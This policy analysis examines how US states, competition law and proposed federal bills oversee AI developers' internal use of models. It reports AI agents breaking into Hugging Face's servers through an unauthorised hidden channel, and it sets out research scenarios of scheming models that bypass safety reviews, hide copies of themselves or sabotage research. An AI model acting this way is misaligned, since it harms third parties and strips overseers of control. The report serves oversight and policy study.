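Suppose the engineers' model powers an agent that the developer retrains every three days, which is slower than Cursor has updated Composer. The developer assesses the agent on 1 January and sends California a summary on 31 March. By then it has trained about 30 newer versions. If it doesn't assess the agent again before the next summary is due on 30 June, the state's latest information will be about 60 versions old by that date.

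Both state laws let the developer define when a model is "substantially modified". Kwon and Casper point out that a developer can treat each change as too small to matter, even if the changes together transform the agent. But the laws apply this test only to the transparency report on a deployed model. If the engineers' use counts as internal, even a large change to the agent triggers no report before the next summary. When the firm was independent, a substantially modified version would have required a new public report.

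The EU's Code is better suited to such an agent. It ties new evaluations to changes in training compute, the computing power a model uses to answer, or the tools it can access. Signatories must also update a Model Report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that a change has materially undermined their case for the model's safety. But the company makes that judgement itself, and a series of small changes may never lead it to reconsider.

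A California developer can choose a longer reporting interval if it is reasonable and the developer notifies the state in writing. New York's amendment improved on this by requiring the office to agree, so the office could refuse a six-month schedule for an agent that changes twice a week.

### What regulators can check

Both states receive summaries without the underlying test results. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. New York will at least know which companies to watch, because they must file with the state, but it won't know from those filings which models they use internally.

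California may not make much use of the summaries it does receive. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports, but not summaries of internal use. It also lets officials pass incident and whistleblower reports to the legislature or the federal government, but does not mention sharing the summaries. New York's law expressly allows its office to share the summaries with other government bodies. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, which generally supports the law, warns that the summaries could become a formality unless the state analyses them and shares what it learns.

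Neither California nor New York requires compute providers, model suppliers or the makers of coding tools to report what they know about a developer. A developer therefore has the same legal duties whether it rents or owns its chips. Integration doesn't remove any records that either state collects now, though it does remove some that a regulator might one day have demanded.

In September 2026 California also enacted two AI auditing laws, AB 1405 and SB 813. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), they create a state-recognised framework that includes independent verification organisations. The laws could give California more qualified auditors, but those auditors can check internal use only if a developer has to give them access or chooses to. New York dropped the audit requirement from RAISE during negotiations, according to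 MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Employees are the main remaining independent source of information. SB 53 bars developers from punishing "covered" employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who files a report through it.

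The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an ordinary engineer who notices that an agent has gained access to a training cluster may not qualify. Other employees still have California's general whistleblower law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility, and the State Assembly's analysis records that they excluded contractors. The list of protected recipients also omits outside evaluators, so an employee in the position Tomek Korbak describes, dismissed over communications with METR, would have to rely on some other protection. RAISE has no whistleblower rules of its own.

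### The Hugging Face attack as a test of SB 53

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, California concluded that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The definition of a "critical safety incident" helps to explain why. It includes:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, if it causes death or injury;
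- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

The attack injured nobody, and there is no sign that it did damage on that scale. Only the rule on deception might have applied. The agents used an unauthorised message board, and OpenAI was testing their hacking skills, not trying to provoke deception. But using a hidden channel isn't necessarily deceiving the developer, and the rule would also have required evidence of the increase in catastrophic risk. New York's definition is the same, so RAISE would probably not have covered the attack either.

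Shorter deadlines would have made little difference. Both states count the deadline from when the developer discovers the incident or has good reason to believe it occurred, and OpenAI took nine days to trace the attack to its own agents. New York's 72-hour deadline would have expired around 23 July, two days after OpenAI told the public.

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked the state to extend the law to models in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This requirement would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, but it might not cover an agent that broke into a coding-tool firm its developer had bought, because the firm might no longer be a third party. OpenAI also asked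 for stronger protection against models that circumvent a developer's internal controls, which could help in that case.

No fine under SB 53 appears to have been made public. Outsiders can't tell how many summaries or incident reports California has received, because both are exempt from its public records law. The state must publish anonymised totals every year from 1 January 2027, but only for incidents and whistleblower reports. New York's first comparable report is due in 2028.

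### The case for light rules

Before 2026, no American state required developers to report regularly on internal use. SB 53 also turned company promises into legal duties, because a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework or for making a materially misleading statement about its compliance. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has passed a similar law, and calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Companies may also be more candid in confidential reports, since a frank public account of an internal model's weaknesses could help an attacker or a competitor.

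Wider duties could be expensive. If two people needed a week to assess one version of the agent, assessing all 30 versions in a quarter would take 300 working days, or nearly five full-time staff. A company with 100 such agents would need more than 450 people, and most of their reports would be about experiments that never left the laboratory. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that a badly drawn line between research and operational use could discourage useful experiments.

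This is a strong argument against assessing every version, but a weaker one against smaller changes, such as defining "extensive" use or stating whether a subsidiary is a third party. Those changes would mostly require California and New York to settle questions that their laws now leave to the companies.

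## Competition law and the Cursor merger

SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor 59 days after signing the merger agreement. US authorities reviewed the deal, but neither of the two merger agencies appears to have published its reasons for allowing it. When competition authorities review a merger, they assess whether it will harm competition, for example by giving the merged company a reason to withhold something its rivals need. They do not normally consider AI safety, or whether outsiders can see how a company uses its models. But some conditions that they attach to mergers could make AI companies easier to oversee.

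### The review of the deal

Companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department and then wait before completing it, as the FTC's *Granting of Requests for Early Termination of the Waiting Period* (2026) explains. The wait is normally 30 days. An agency that wants to look more closely sends a "second request" for documents and data. Answering it usually takes months, and the companies must then wait another 30 days.

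Public accounts of the Cursor review don't give the filing date, name the reviewing agency, or mention a second request. SatNews (2026), a trade publication, wrote on 13 August that reviews by "Federal trade authorities" were nearly complete, and the deal closed the next day. That timetable makes a full second request unlikely. The companies may have filed some weeks after signing, or withdrawn and resubmitted their filing, a common way to give an agency another 30 days.

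Such silence is normal because US law keeps merger filings confidential and the agencies rarely explain a decision not to act. Companies reported 1,944 transactions in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the think tank American Action Forum. The agencies do announce when they end a waiting period early because they see no competition problem. The FTC did this in June for Musk's purchase of Mesh Optical, which makes optical links for AI data centers (The Next Web, *FTC clears Musk to acquire SpaceX alumni startup Mesh*, 2026). Two commissioners also issued statements when the FTC ended its review of the quantum computing company IonQ's purchase of a chip maker. There is no known statement of this kind about Cursor.

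The agencies may also have started with less information than they would have had a year earlier. In February 2026 a federal court in Texas struck down an expanded merger filing form, according to the law firm Goodwin's survey, *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026). The expanded form had required companies to describe any supply relationships between them, but the older form, back in use by March, does not.

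No foreign approval has come to light either. The EU's thresholds depend mainly on turnover in the previous financial year, so a fast-growing company can be worth $60 billion before its European sales are large enough to meet them. Germany can also review a deal because of its price if the target does substantial business there. Oppenhoff's *Focus on Antitrust Law* (2026) discusses a recent German ruling on that rule in a case about Meta's purchase of the software company Kustomer.

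The FTC can still challenge a merger years after the waiting period ends, because the end of that period is not an approval. It did so with Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, but lost at trial in November 2025 and has appealed.

### How authorities judge a merger between supplier and customer

A merger between a supplier and its customer does not remove a direct competitor. According to a former Justice Department official in *SpaceX-Tesla merger could face antitrust scrutiny* (Gold, 2026), regulators tend to see such deals as good for competition because they can make supply chains more efficient. The main worry is foreclosure, which means denying rivals an input or access to customers, or offering either on worse terms. For instance, SpaceX could withhold Grok from other coding tools or remove other developers' models from Cursor.

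The European Commission's established test, as PYMNTS summarises it, has three steps:

1. **Ability:** could the merged company harm rivals by withholding the input or closing off the customers?
2. **Incentive:** would it make more money by doing so?
3. **Effect:** would this harm competition, and not just one competitor?

Authorities then weigh any harm against savings that may benefit customers.

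Any case against the Cursor deal would have been weakest on whether the merged company had the ability to shut out competitors. IPWatchdog's *Re-Spacing Cursor in the AI Stack* (2026), an opinion article published before the companies signed the merger agreement, argued that programmers had many other coding tools and that SpaceX's and Cursor's models were behind the best. It contrasted the deal with Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm, whose chip designs many of Nvidia's competitors used. The FTC sued to stop that purchase in December 2021, and Nvidia abandoned it two months later. The article also noted that SpaceX and Cursor competed with each other, since xAI had its own coding model, but considered the overlap marginal.

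The usual saving comes from removing a double markup. Suppose one company sells the only model and another sells the only tool that uses it. At a monthly price of *p* dollars, the tool attracts (100 − *p*) thousand subscribers, and neither company has any running costs. The model's maker earns most by charging the tool's maker $50 per subscriber. The tool's maker adds its own margin and charges $75, so 25,000 people subscribe. A merged company would earn most by charging subscribers $50, and 50,000 people would subscribe. Customers would pay $25 less a month, and total monthly profit would rise from $1.875 million to $2.5 million.

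The saving is smaller where competition already keeps markups low, as it may in coding tools. A contract can also produce the same saving, for example if the tool's maker pays a fixed fee and gets the model at cost. Authorities therefore count only savings that require the merger. Much of what SpaceX and Cursor hoped to gain might fail this test, because they had already trained Grok 4.5 together under contract.

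### When withholding a model pays

Suppose a company sells its model to a rival coding tool and earns a margin of $10 a month on each of the tool's users. It also has its own tool, on which it earns $30 per user. If it withholds the model, it loses $10 on every user of the rival tool and gains $30 on each one who switches. If *d* is the share who switch, its profit changes by

30*d* − 10 dollars per user

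Withholding is therefore profitable if more than one in three users switch. With 1,000 users, the company loses $10,000 by withholding. If 250 users switch, it gains $7,500, for a net loss of $2,500, while if 400 switch, it gains $12,000, for a net gain of $2,000. A model developer without a coding tool gains nothing when users switch, so it would keep selling.

Other costs and benefits move the break-even point, as these invented cases show.

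| Situation | Loss per user cut off | Share who must switch |
|---|---|---|
| Basic case | $10 | More than 33% |
| 40% of users keep buying the model directly, at the same margin | $6 | More than 20% |
| Supplying the rival helps it copy the model, which costs the supplier $5 per user | $5 | More than 17% |
| The rival's owner retaliates, which costs the supplier $5 per user | $15 | More than 50% |

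OpenAI had reasons to expect a low break-even point when it announced its withdrawal from Cursor. Programmers could have kept buying its models with their own API keys, and OpenAI feared that SpaceX would copy its models. IDC argued that losing Cursor as a managed route to OpenAI's models would make Codex more important to programmers, which helped explain why OpenAI was willing to give up the revenue. Anthropic had more to fear from retaliation because it rents chips from SpaceX. OpenAI's later agreement with SpaceX shows that better terms can quickly change whether withdrawal is worthwhile.

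OpenAI had some incentive to withhold its models from Cursor even before SpaceX bought it, because OpenAI owned Codex, a competing product. The merger added the fear that its models would be copied. The incentive to win customers by withholding models explains Anthropic's blocks on OpenAI's and xAI's engineers less well, because those engineers were unlikely to become paying users of Claude Code. Any commercial gain from those blocks would have come from slowing a rival's research.

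The same test applies to SpaceX's chips. If Anthropic lost them, Claude Code might become slower or more expensive, and some of its users might move to Grok Build. But Anthropic's rent should reach about $3.1 billion a month, roughly eight times Cursor's recent monthly revenue of about $380 million. SpaceX would need to earn that much more from coding, even before costs, to replace the rent. The rent no longer protects Anthropic if SpaceX can easily find another tenant, as SpaceX says it can.

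Neither a low break-even point nor an actual cut-off is illegal in itself. By Cursor's account, OpenAI's models made up only a small part of its traffic, so losing them might have hurt Cursor without much effect on competition. US courts also rarely force a company to supply a competitor.

European law goes further when a company is dominant. In June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to readmit rival AI assistants to WhatsApp free of charge while it investigates, as Goodwin reports. It had provisionally found Meta dominant in consumer messaging. Dominance would be harder to show for Anthropic or OpenAI, because programmers can choose among several strong coding models. However, the Commission's final guidelines on dominant companies recognise that linked products can reinforce a strong position, according to White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its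 final guidelines*. That could matter for a company that owns the chips, the model and the editor.

### Partnerships and hiring deals

Companies can get much of what a merger offers without merging. In January 2024 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to supply information about their partnerships. A year later its staff published a report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, which covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had obtained rights to a share of the developers' revenue and some rights to be consulted, and the developers had to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services.

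The staff were concerned that the partnerships could make computing power and skilled engineers harder for other companies to obtain, make it costly for a developer to change providers, and give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others lacked. The last concern complicates the view that compute providers see little beyond chips, power and traffic, because a provider that is also an investor may negotiate for much more. The report did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

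In a hiring deal, a large company hires a start-up's founders and main engineers and takes a nonexclusive licence to its technology. US merger notification rules cover purchases of shares, assets and certain other ownership interests, so Goodwin concludes that many hiring deals need no filing. Its largest example is Nvidia's $20 billion arrangement with the chip company Groq. In coding tools, Google hired Windsurf's two co-founders and some of its researchers in July 2025, after OpenAI's planned purchase of the company fell through.

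US senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal cited both deals in February 2026 when they urged the agencies to investigate. They wrote that such arrangements "function as de facto mergers" (Senator Warren's office, 2026). FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had said in January that the agency was examining whether companies structured these deals to avoid review. By July no US enforcement action had followed. Nobody has settled whether a licence combined with hiring counts as buying "assets".

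Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has a more flexible test. In 2024 it decided it could review Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of the AI start-up Inflection, then cleared the deal. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI fell outside its merger powers, because Microsoft's influence had not grown into control. In the EU, Nvidia has challenged the Commission's decision to accept Italy's request to review Nvidia's purchase of the software company Run:ai, which was below the EU's thresholds. The judgment will affect how easily authorities can review small but important AI deals.

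Hiring deals matter for oversight as well as competition. Like a merger, they can turn a coding-tool firm's engineers into internal users of a developer's models, but a merger produces a filing that an official reads, and a hiring deal may not.

The Commission is also revising its merger guidelines, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig expected a final version in the last quarter of 2026. The April 2026 draft includes what the legal publisher Chambers calls dynamic foreclosure, in which a merged company worsens rivals' access to future innovation or critical data. Cursor's record of how programmers react to AI-written code could be such data. The ICLE, a research centre critical of the draft, argues that theories like this depend on contestable predictions about distant markets. This objection is partly persuasive here because nobody has published a measurement of how much Cursor's data improved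 Grok.

### Using competition remedies for oversight

SatNews reported that SpaceX intended to use Cursor on software for its rockets' flight computers and for routing traffic among more than 10,000 satellites. The safety of that use is a serious question but has little bearing on competition. An authority could, however, treat safety as part of a product's quality, which merger review considers. That approach would work better for a chatbot's behaviour towards customers than for internal research agents, because customers don't buy those agents and can't compare them.

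European governments have slightly more room to act. To protect "legitimate public interests", they can sometimes intervene in mergers that would otherwise be cleared, and the Commission's draft offers new guidance on when, according to The Brussels Times' *EU drafts stricter merger rules to tackle 'killer acquisitions' and market power*. Stöhr and Budzinski warn in ProMarket's *2026 EU Draft Merger Guidelines* that bringing industrial and security policy into merger control could entrench large companies and let businesses capture the process. A broad safety exception would carry the same risk, since companies would claim that their mergers made AI safer.

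Competition remedies may be more useful for oversight than the legal test. An authority that is concerned about a merger can approve it with conditions, several of which resemble safety measures.

| Remedy | Purpose in competition law | Possible benefit for oversight | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to supply | Keeps an input available to rivals | Keeps an outside company involved that sees part of the work | Could force a supplier to serve a customer it considers dangerous |
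| Information barrier | Stops staff from using a rival's secrets | Limits which people and agents can reach sensitive systems | Could keep safety staff from seeing the whole record |
| Monitoring trustee | Checks that the company obeys the conditions | Gives an outsider lasting access to staff and records | Checks only what the conditions cover |

In 2018 the FTC let the defence company Northrop Grumman buy Orbital ATK, which made rocket motors for missiles, including those of Northrop's competitors. The FTC required Northrop to keep supplying the motors on fair terms and to separate the motor business from the rest of the company with an information barrier. The Defense Department could appoint a compliance officer to monitor this. The case is a useful precedent because the department that could appoint the monitor understood missiles. A government AI safety institute could appoint the monitor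 in an AI merger.

Such an order could have required SpaceX to keep offering other developers' models in Cursor and to withhold from the Grok team what Cursor learned about those developers' prices and release plans. The restriction would have had to cover AI agents as well as employees, since an agent with access to both Cursor's and the Grok team's data could pass information between them without being asked. To check compliance, a trustee would have needed records of what SpaceX's internal agents could read and change, which a safety inspector would also want.

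US agencies have become more willing to accept such conditions. Goodwin cites Boeing's purchase of Spirit AeroSystems, where the settlement required the sale of some businesses and continued supply to Boeing's rivals. But an authority can impose conditions only if it can show that the merger threatens competition. No conditions on the Cursor deal are publicly known, and a company that builds its own coding agent, as Google did, does not go through merger review.

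### Would fewer companies be safer?

Competition law generally assumes that more independent companies are better. This is less obvious for dangerous technologies, because supervising fewer companies takes fewer experts. Keeping a permanent team the size of METR's at Anthropic (about two and a half full-time staff) at every company would take ten people for four companies and thirty for twelve.

Having fewer competitors may also reduce the pressure on companies to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that can develop AI faster by taking fewer precautions. In the model, adding teams could increase the danger by giving each team more reason to cut corners. The danger also rose when teams knew more about one another's progress, so letting rivals observe each other could make the race more dangerous. The model leaves out regulators, customers and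 whistleblowers, all of whom can punish a company for carelessness.

Competition law can make it harder for AI companies to slow development. An agreement among rivals to delay better products looks much like an illegal cartel, even if its purpose is safety. In February 2026 the FTC and the Justice Department began asking for views on new guidance for collaboration between competitors. Such guidance could clarify which safety agreements AI companies can lawfully make without merging.

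Concentration also has drawbacks for oversight. Independent companies can notice each other's failures, as Hugging Face did when OpenAI's agents attacked it. They also compete for staff, so an engineer who reports misconduct has more places to apply if there are ten developers than if there are three. The Commission's draft guidelines already count lost employment options for specialised workers as a possible harm from a merger, but because of the effect on pay and conditions rather than on whistleblowing.

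Very large companies may also be harder for governments to restrain. Cleary Gottlieb (2026) reported that when the Commission published its draft, its competition chief, Teresa Ribera, said merger control should prevent "an accumulation of power that can be abused". SpaceX launches American military satellites, so penalising its AI division would put the US government in a dispute with a supplier it needs. Goodwin advises companies that officials outside the competition agencies may influence politically important merger decisions in the United States. A regulator might find three such companies easier to oversee in principle but have less freedom to act against them.

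The claimed benefits of concentration come mainly from having fewer frontier developers, and the Cursor merger did little to reduce their number. Cursor was training a larger model of its own but relied on SpaceX's chips to do so. SpaceX remained in the race with more users, more data and, in IDC's view, more pressure to improve Grok. The merger therefore removed an independent company without clearly slowing the race.

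## Proposals for overseeing internal use

Large AI developers must summarise the risks of internal use for California, and soon for New York, but neither state can easily check what they write. Merger review doesn't normally cover these risks. Since 2025, researchers, companies and members of Congress have proposed stronger measures, from voluntary testing before internal use to government evaluators stationed inside companies and emergency orders to stop using a model. Most would apply equally to companies that own their clusters and companies that rent them. Integrated companies could also take on specific duties, such as reporting how they divide their computing power between customers, training and internal agents.

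### Apollo Research's two scenarios

The 2025 Apollo Research report by Stix and colleagues focuses on two ways internal use could go badly wrong. Both begin with a company using a very capable model to automate its own AI research.

In the first scenario, people lose control of the AI. Faster research could contribute to this, because each new model might replace the last before anyone had finished checking it. Suppose algorithms improve threefold each year, meaning that the same performance takes a third of the training compute a year later. If AI raises that to ninefold, the threefold gain takes only six months (9^0.5 = 3), so the pace doubles. METR later estimated roughly the same speedup for Anthropic's overall progress.

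The danger grows if the model is scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. A model told to improve AI research might find that safety reviews slow it down and that extra computing power helps. If it secretly bypassed a review and did better research as a result, training would reward it for doing so. Over many rounds of training, it might learn to hide copies of itself or to sabotage research that could expose it. This scenario is speculative. OpenAI's agents did use an unauthorised message board, but their main aim seems to have been to pass a test.

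In the second scenario, the AI obeys, but only a few people can give it orders. Executives with exclusive access to the company's best model could use it to gain economic or political power or, in the extreme case, overthrow an elected government. A coup normally needs many human helpers, any of whom might refuse or reveal the plan. Stix and colleagues add that a sudden jump in capability might come from better software on existing chips, with no new data center to alert outsiders. A compute provider would also have little to notice, so renting compute would offer hardly more protection than owning it.

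### Rules that apply before a product goes on sale

Stix and colleagues also examined how the United States regulates other dangerous products before companies sell them:

- **Biological agents:** a laboratory must register with the Department of Health and Human Services before it may possess or use an agent such as the Ebola virus. It needs plans for security, biosafety and incidents.
- **New chemicals:** a company doing research on small quantities must assess the health risks and warn everyone who may come into contact with the substance, including its own staff. Before test marketing, it must satisfy the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that the risk is not unreasonable, and state the maximum quantity and number of people exposed.
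- **New pesticides:** a manufacturer needs an experimental use permit from the EPA, which considers earlier toxicity tests.

These duties begin with possession or use, whereas much AI regulation begins with release. The chemical rules are probably the most useful precedent because they become stricter as exposure grows. Under similar rules, a developer could assess the risks itself before trying a new model in a small experiment, but would need permission before giving thousands of agents access to its production code. The permit could limit how many agents run and what they may change. Unlike a chemical that the EPA has approved for a test, a model can be retrained every few days, so the permit would need frequent renewal.

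### What Apollo recommended

Stix and colleagues addressed five recommendations to companies:

1. **Test before internal use.** Companies should extend their safety policies to internal models and test these for scheming and for the ability to evade control. Bad results would trigger restrictions, such as a cap on how much critical code the model may write on its own.
2. **Limit who can use the model.** A written policy should state which employees and which AI systems have access, and for what purposes. Security researchers might get full access and sales staff none.
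3. **Separate testing from approval.** An internal team would run the tests and apply the restrictions. An independent board would decide whether to allow internal use, and could audit permissions and review usage.
4. **Inform selected people.** Before internal use begins, the staff concerned and selected government agencies should receive the usage policy and a system card, much like the model card that a company publishes with a new release.
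5. **Plan for disasters with the government.** The company would write a safety case for internal use. Any incident that undermined the safety case would trigger an agreed emergency plan.

The fourth recommendation would do most for outsiders because it would give officials, in confidence, roughly what customers and researchers learn when a company releases a model. But the company would write the card, and the board that checked it might not stay independent. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that an outside board can fail if others can disband or overrule it, and cite OpenAI's former board as evidence. They suggest that government officials could take over the board's role once models become a national security concern.

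They also suggest that governments could reward cooperation with energy supplies, physical protection or faster permits. An integrated company with its own power plants would have less need for the energy. Without a legal duty to take part, the companies with the most to hide would be the least likely to do so.

### Turning good practice into law

Kwon and Casper describe several legal remedies and their drawbacks but recommend none. One is a law that could apply according to what a system does, for example if the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. The law would apply equally whether the engineers using an unreleased model worked for the developer, an independent firm or a newly bought subsidiary. However, regulators would mostly have to accept the company's own description of the system.

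A numerical threshold would be easier to check. Kwon and Casper suggest counting inference compute, the computing power used to run a trained model. But lawmakers could not just reuse their training thresholds. Suppose 1,000 chips running internal agents together produce a million tokens a second, at 200 billion operations per token. The agents would use about 1.7 × 10^22 operations a day and would need 16 years to reach 10^26, the training threshold in California's law. A threshold low enough to cover them within a month would have to be about 200 times lower, and it would also cover harmless work such as searching a large archive.

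Kwon and Casper also propose new assessments when certain events occur, such as a test that reveals sophisticated deception or a model's first use in a high-stakes task. Between assessments, companies could keep continuous records of changes, test results and incidents for regulators to inspect. These would replace some of the records that an outside model supplier keeps. An inspector could pick a date and ask which version was running, what had changed and who had approved it. But the inspector would need the expertise to understand the answers, and might not notice if the company had left something out.

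Companies can fairly object that such records contain trade secrets. To address this, Kwon and Casper propose an intermediary with secure facilities, expert staff and strict confidentiality rules. They cite banking, nuclear power and medicines as precedents, and would let regulators see the underlying test data as well as summaries.

The penalties under discussion include fines scaled to revenue, personal liability for executives who knowingly mislead regulators, and a ban on releasing models until internal use complies with the law. A release ban could seriously hurt a company that sells a popular coding agent, but it would not deter a company from misusing a model it never meant to release.

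### Evaluators inside companies

How much the public should know is disputed. Stix and colleagues would disclose little beyond general safety arrangements, partly to avoid encouraging a race. In a 2026 proposal, METR calls for telling the public more about the danger that developers lose control of frontier AI. In its January 2025 essay on internal models, METR accepted that transparency can conflict with security. It asked companies to publish their policies on decisions to scale up, disclosing dangerous capabilities and reducing the risks of internal use, without revealing everything about their models.

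Two months later, in advice to the White House on AI policy, METR recommended measuring how far the leading American developers had automated their research. After its 2026 study of four companies, METR called for periodic outside assessments of internal use across the industry. A published assessment partly makes up for the absence of customers, because the public hears from an outsider who has seen the evidence. The company would have to give the evaluator access to its models, internal data and staff. If the terms are voluntary, the company can still decline or redact the most important findings.

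Evaluators who work inside a company can also test its safeguards. According to METR's *Updates*, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October 2026, METR reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, conducted with someone from Redwood Research. No customer or compute provider could have found these weaknesses. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that frontier developers engage at least one qualified independent evaluator and publish regular risk reports.

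Evaluators who stay for years may come to see problems as the company does. Moving them between companies would help, but each company would worry more about its secrets reaching a rival. Hackers can also target evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other they probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes neither exposed sensitive information. Stix and colleagues suggest that outside experts sign confidentiality agreements and, if necessary, work on the company's premises in a secure environment from which they can't remove data.

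Finding enough evaluators may be harder than funding them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. METR alone raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but the work requires people who understand how companies train and run frontier models, and AI companies want to hire the same people. A rushed deadline could lead companies to choose whichever auditor is available or asks the fewest questions.

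### Bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, and its evaluations would cover scheming and loss of control. But Kwon and Casper found that it would largely miss internal use. The Act would be enforced mainly by a ban on deploying a model without complying, and a model counts as deployed only when it leaves the developer's custody. Officials would also have to know which company to ask, and a developer could use a powerful model internally for years without officials learning that it existed.

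The main safety bill for most of late 2026 has been the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Trahan has since revised it, but Obernolte has not formally supported the revision so far. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have published a discussion draft of a stricter bill, the SAFE AI Act. Anthropic had meanwhile circulated its own draft, which Politico published on 16 October.

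The table compares the three texts. Its entries for the July version of FRONTIER come from summaries by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) and PolicyRisk, a legislation tracker. The SAFE column follows Hashim and colleagues. Most details of Anthropic's draft come from Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

| | FRONTIER, July version | SAFE, discussion draft | Anthropic's draft |
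|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Large developers report catastrophic risks from it | Testing before it begins | Government could block a model's "use" as well as its release |
| Who evaluates | Independent organisations licensed by the government | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent evaluators who register with the Commerce Department; the company may pay them |
| Power to stop a model | Commerce Secretary can suspend development, deployment or internal use if catastrophe is imminent | Commerce Secretary can block release and order emergency halts | Commerce must persuade a federal court |
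| State law | Overrides state rules on frontier developers' transparency, audits and incident reports | Leaves stronger state laws in force | Overrides much the same rules, and stops states from suspending models over catastrophic risk |

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act no longer overrides stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also leaves them in force, and would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. On its own, this approval requirement would add little oversight of models that stay inside the company.

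SAFE would restore the most outside information, because government evaluators would see a model before any customer did, even if it was never released. The final text will have to specify how much a model can change before it needs a new test, since an agent retrained every few hours could otherwise keep evaluators permanently busy. The draft also gives CAISI, the Commerce Department's center for AI testing and standards, power over the pace of development. CAISI could make companies set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow or on what goes into developing them, and could require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. But most of the draft would take effect only after 18 months. At the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, 18 months would bring as much progress as three years at the earlier rate.

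Under FRONTIER, licensed organisations would judge whether a very large developer's safety framework would adequately reduce catastrophic risk if the company followed it. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that this allows standards to improve without a new law each time. These organisations would also need evidence of what the company's agents do, because a good framework is useful only if the company follows it. In the July version, each violation could cost a company up to $1 million a day, or $365 million over a year, which equals three and a half days of the rent Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX.

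Anthropic's draft has a weaker check on evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI predicts that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. A company could not make an evaluator's pay depend on the result, but it could choose a more lenient evaluator next time. However, the draft would require evaluators to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours.

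The texts differ most sharply on who can stop a model. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to show a court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's law defines as catastrophic. The risk would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The court would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh an order's harm to the developer, its users and the public.

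A court would protect companies against an official who wanted to punish them for political reasons, which is a concern for a company in dispute with the government. But an agent can do a lot of damage while lawyers prepare a petition. FRONTIER's July version is a reasonable compromise. The Commerce Secretary could act first, but provisional orders would lapse after about 45 days. Final orders would generally last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew them.

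Anthropic's draft bill does not include faster AI research among the dangers that would justify blocking a model. Quartz (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's policy framework listed AI-accelerated AI development as one of four catastrophic risks. Hashim says the draft has useful provisions on automated research and on models escaping containment, so the omission concerns only the power to block. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the wording on state law. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who said the draft left out some things the company wants. The company was still working out whether its newer ideas on pacing could become law.

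FRONTIER's supporters answer the objection about cost by limiting who has to comply. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says the bill covers only a handful of companies and ties coverage to spending on AI research. Anthropic's framework would also count research spending of more than $1 billion. A spending test suits internal use better than California's revenue test because it could cover a developer that kept its best models to itself and sold little.

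### Reporting how a company divides its computing power

A regulator limiting the inputs to AI development, as SAFE would allow, would need to know how companies use their chips. An integrated company could report each quarter how much computing power went to training and experiments, to paying customers and to internal agents. The report would replace some of the information a compute provider might have had, and would also show the split between customer and staff use, which a provider normally can't see.

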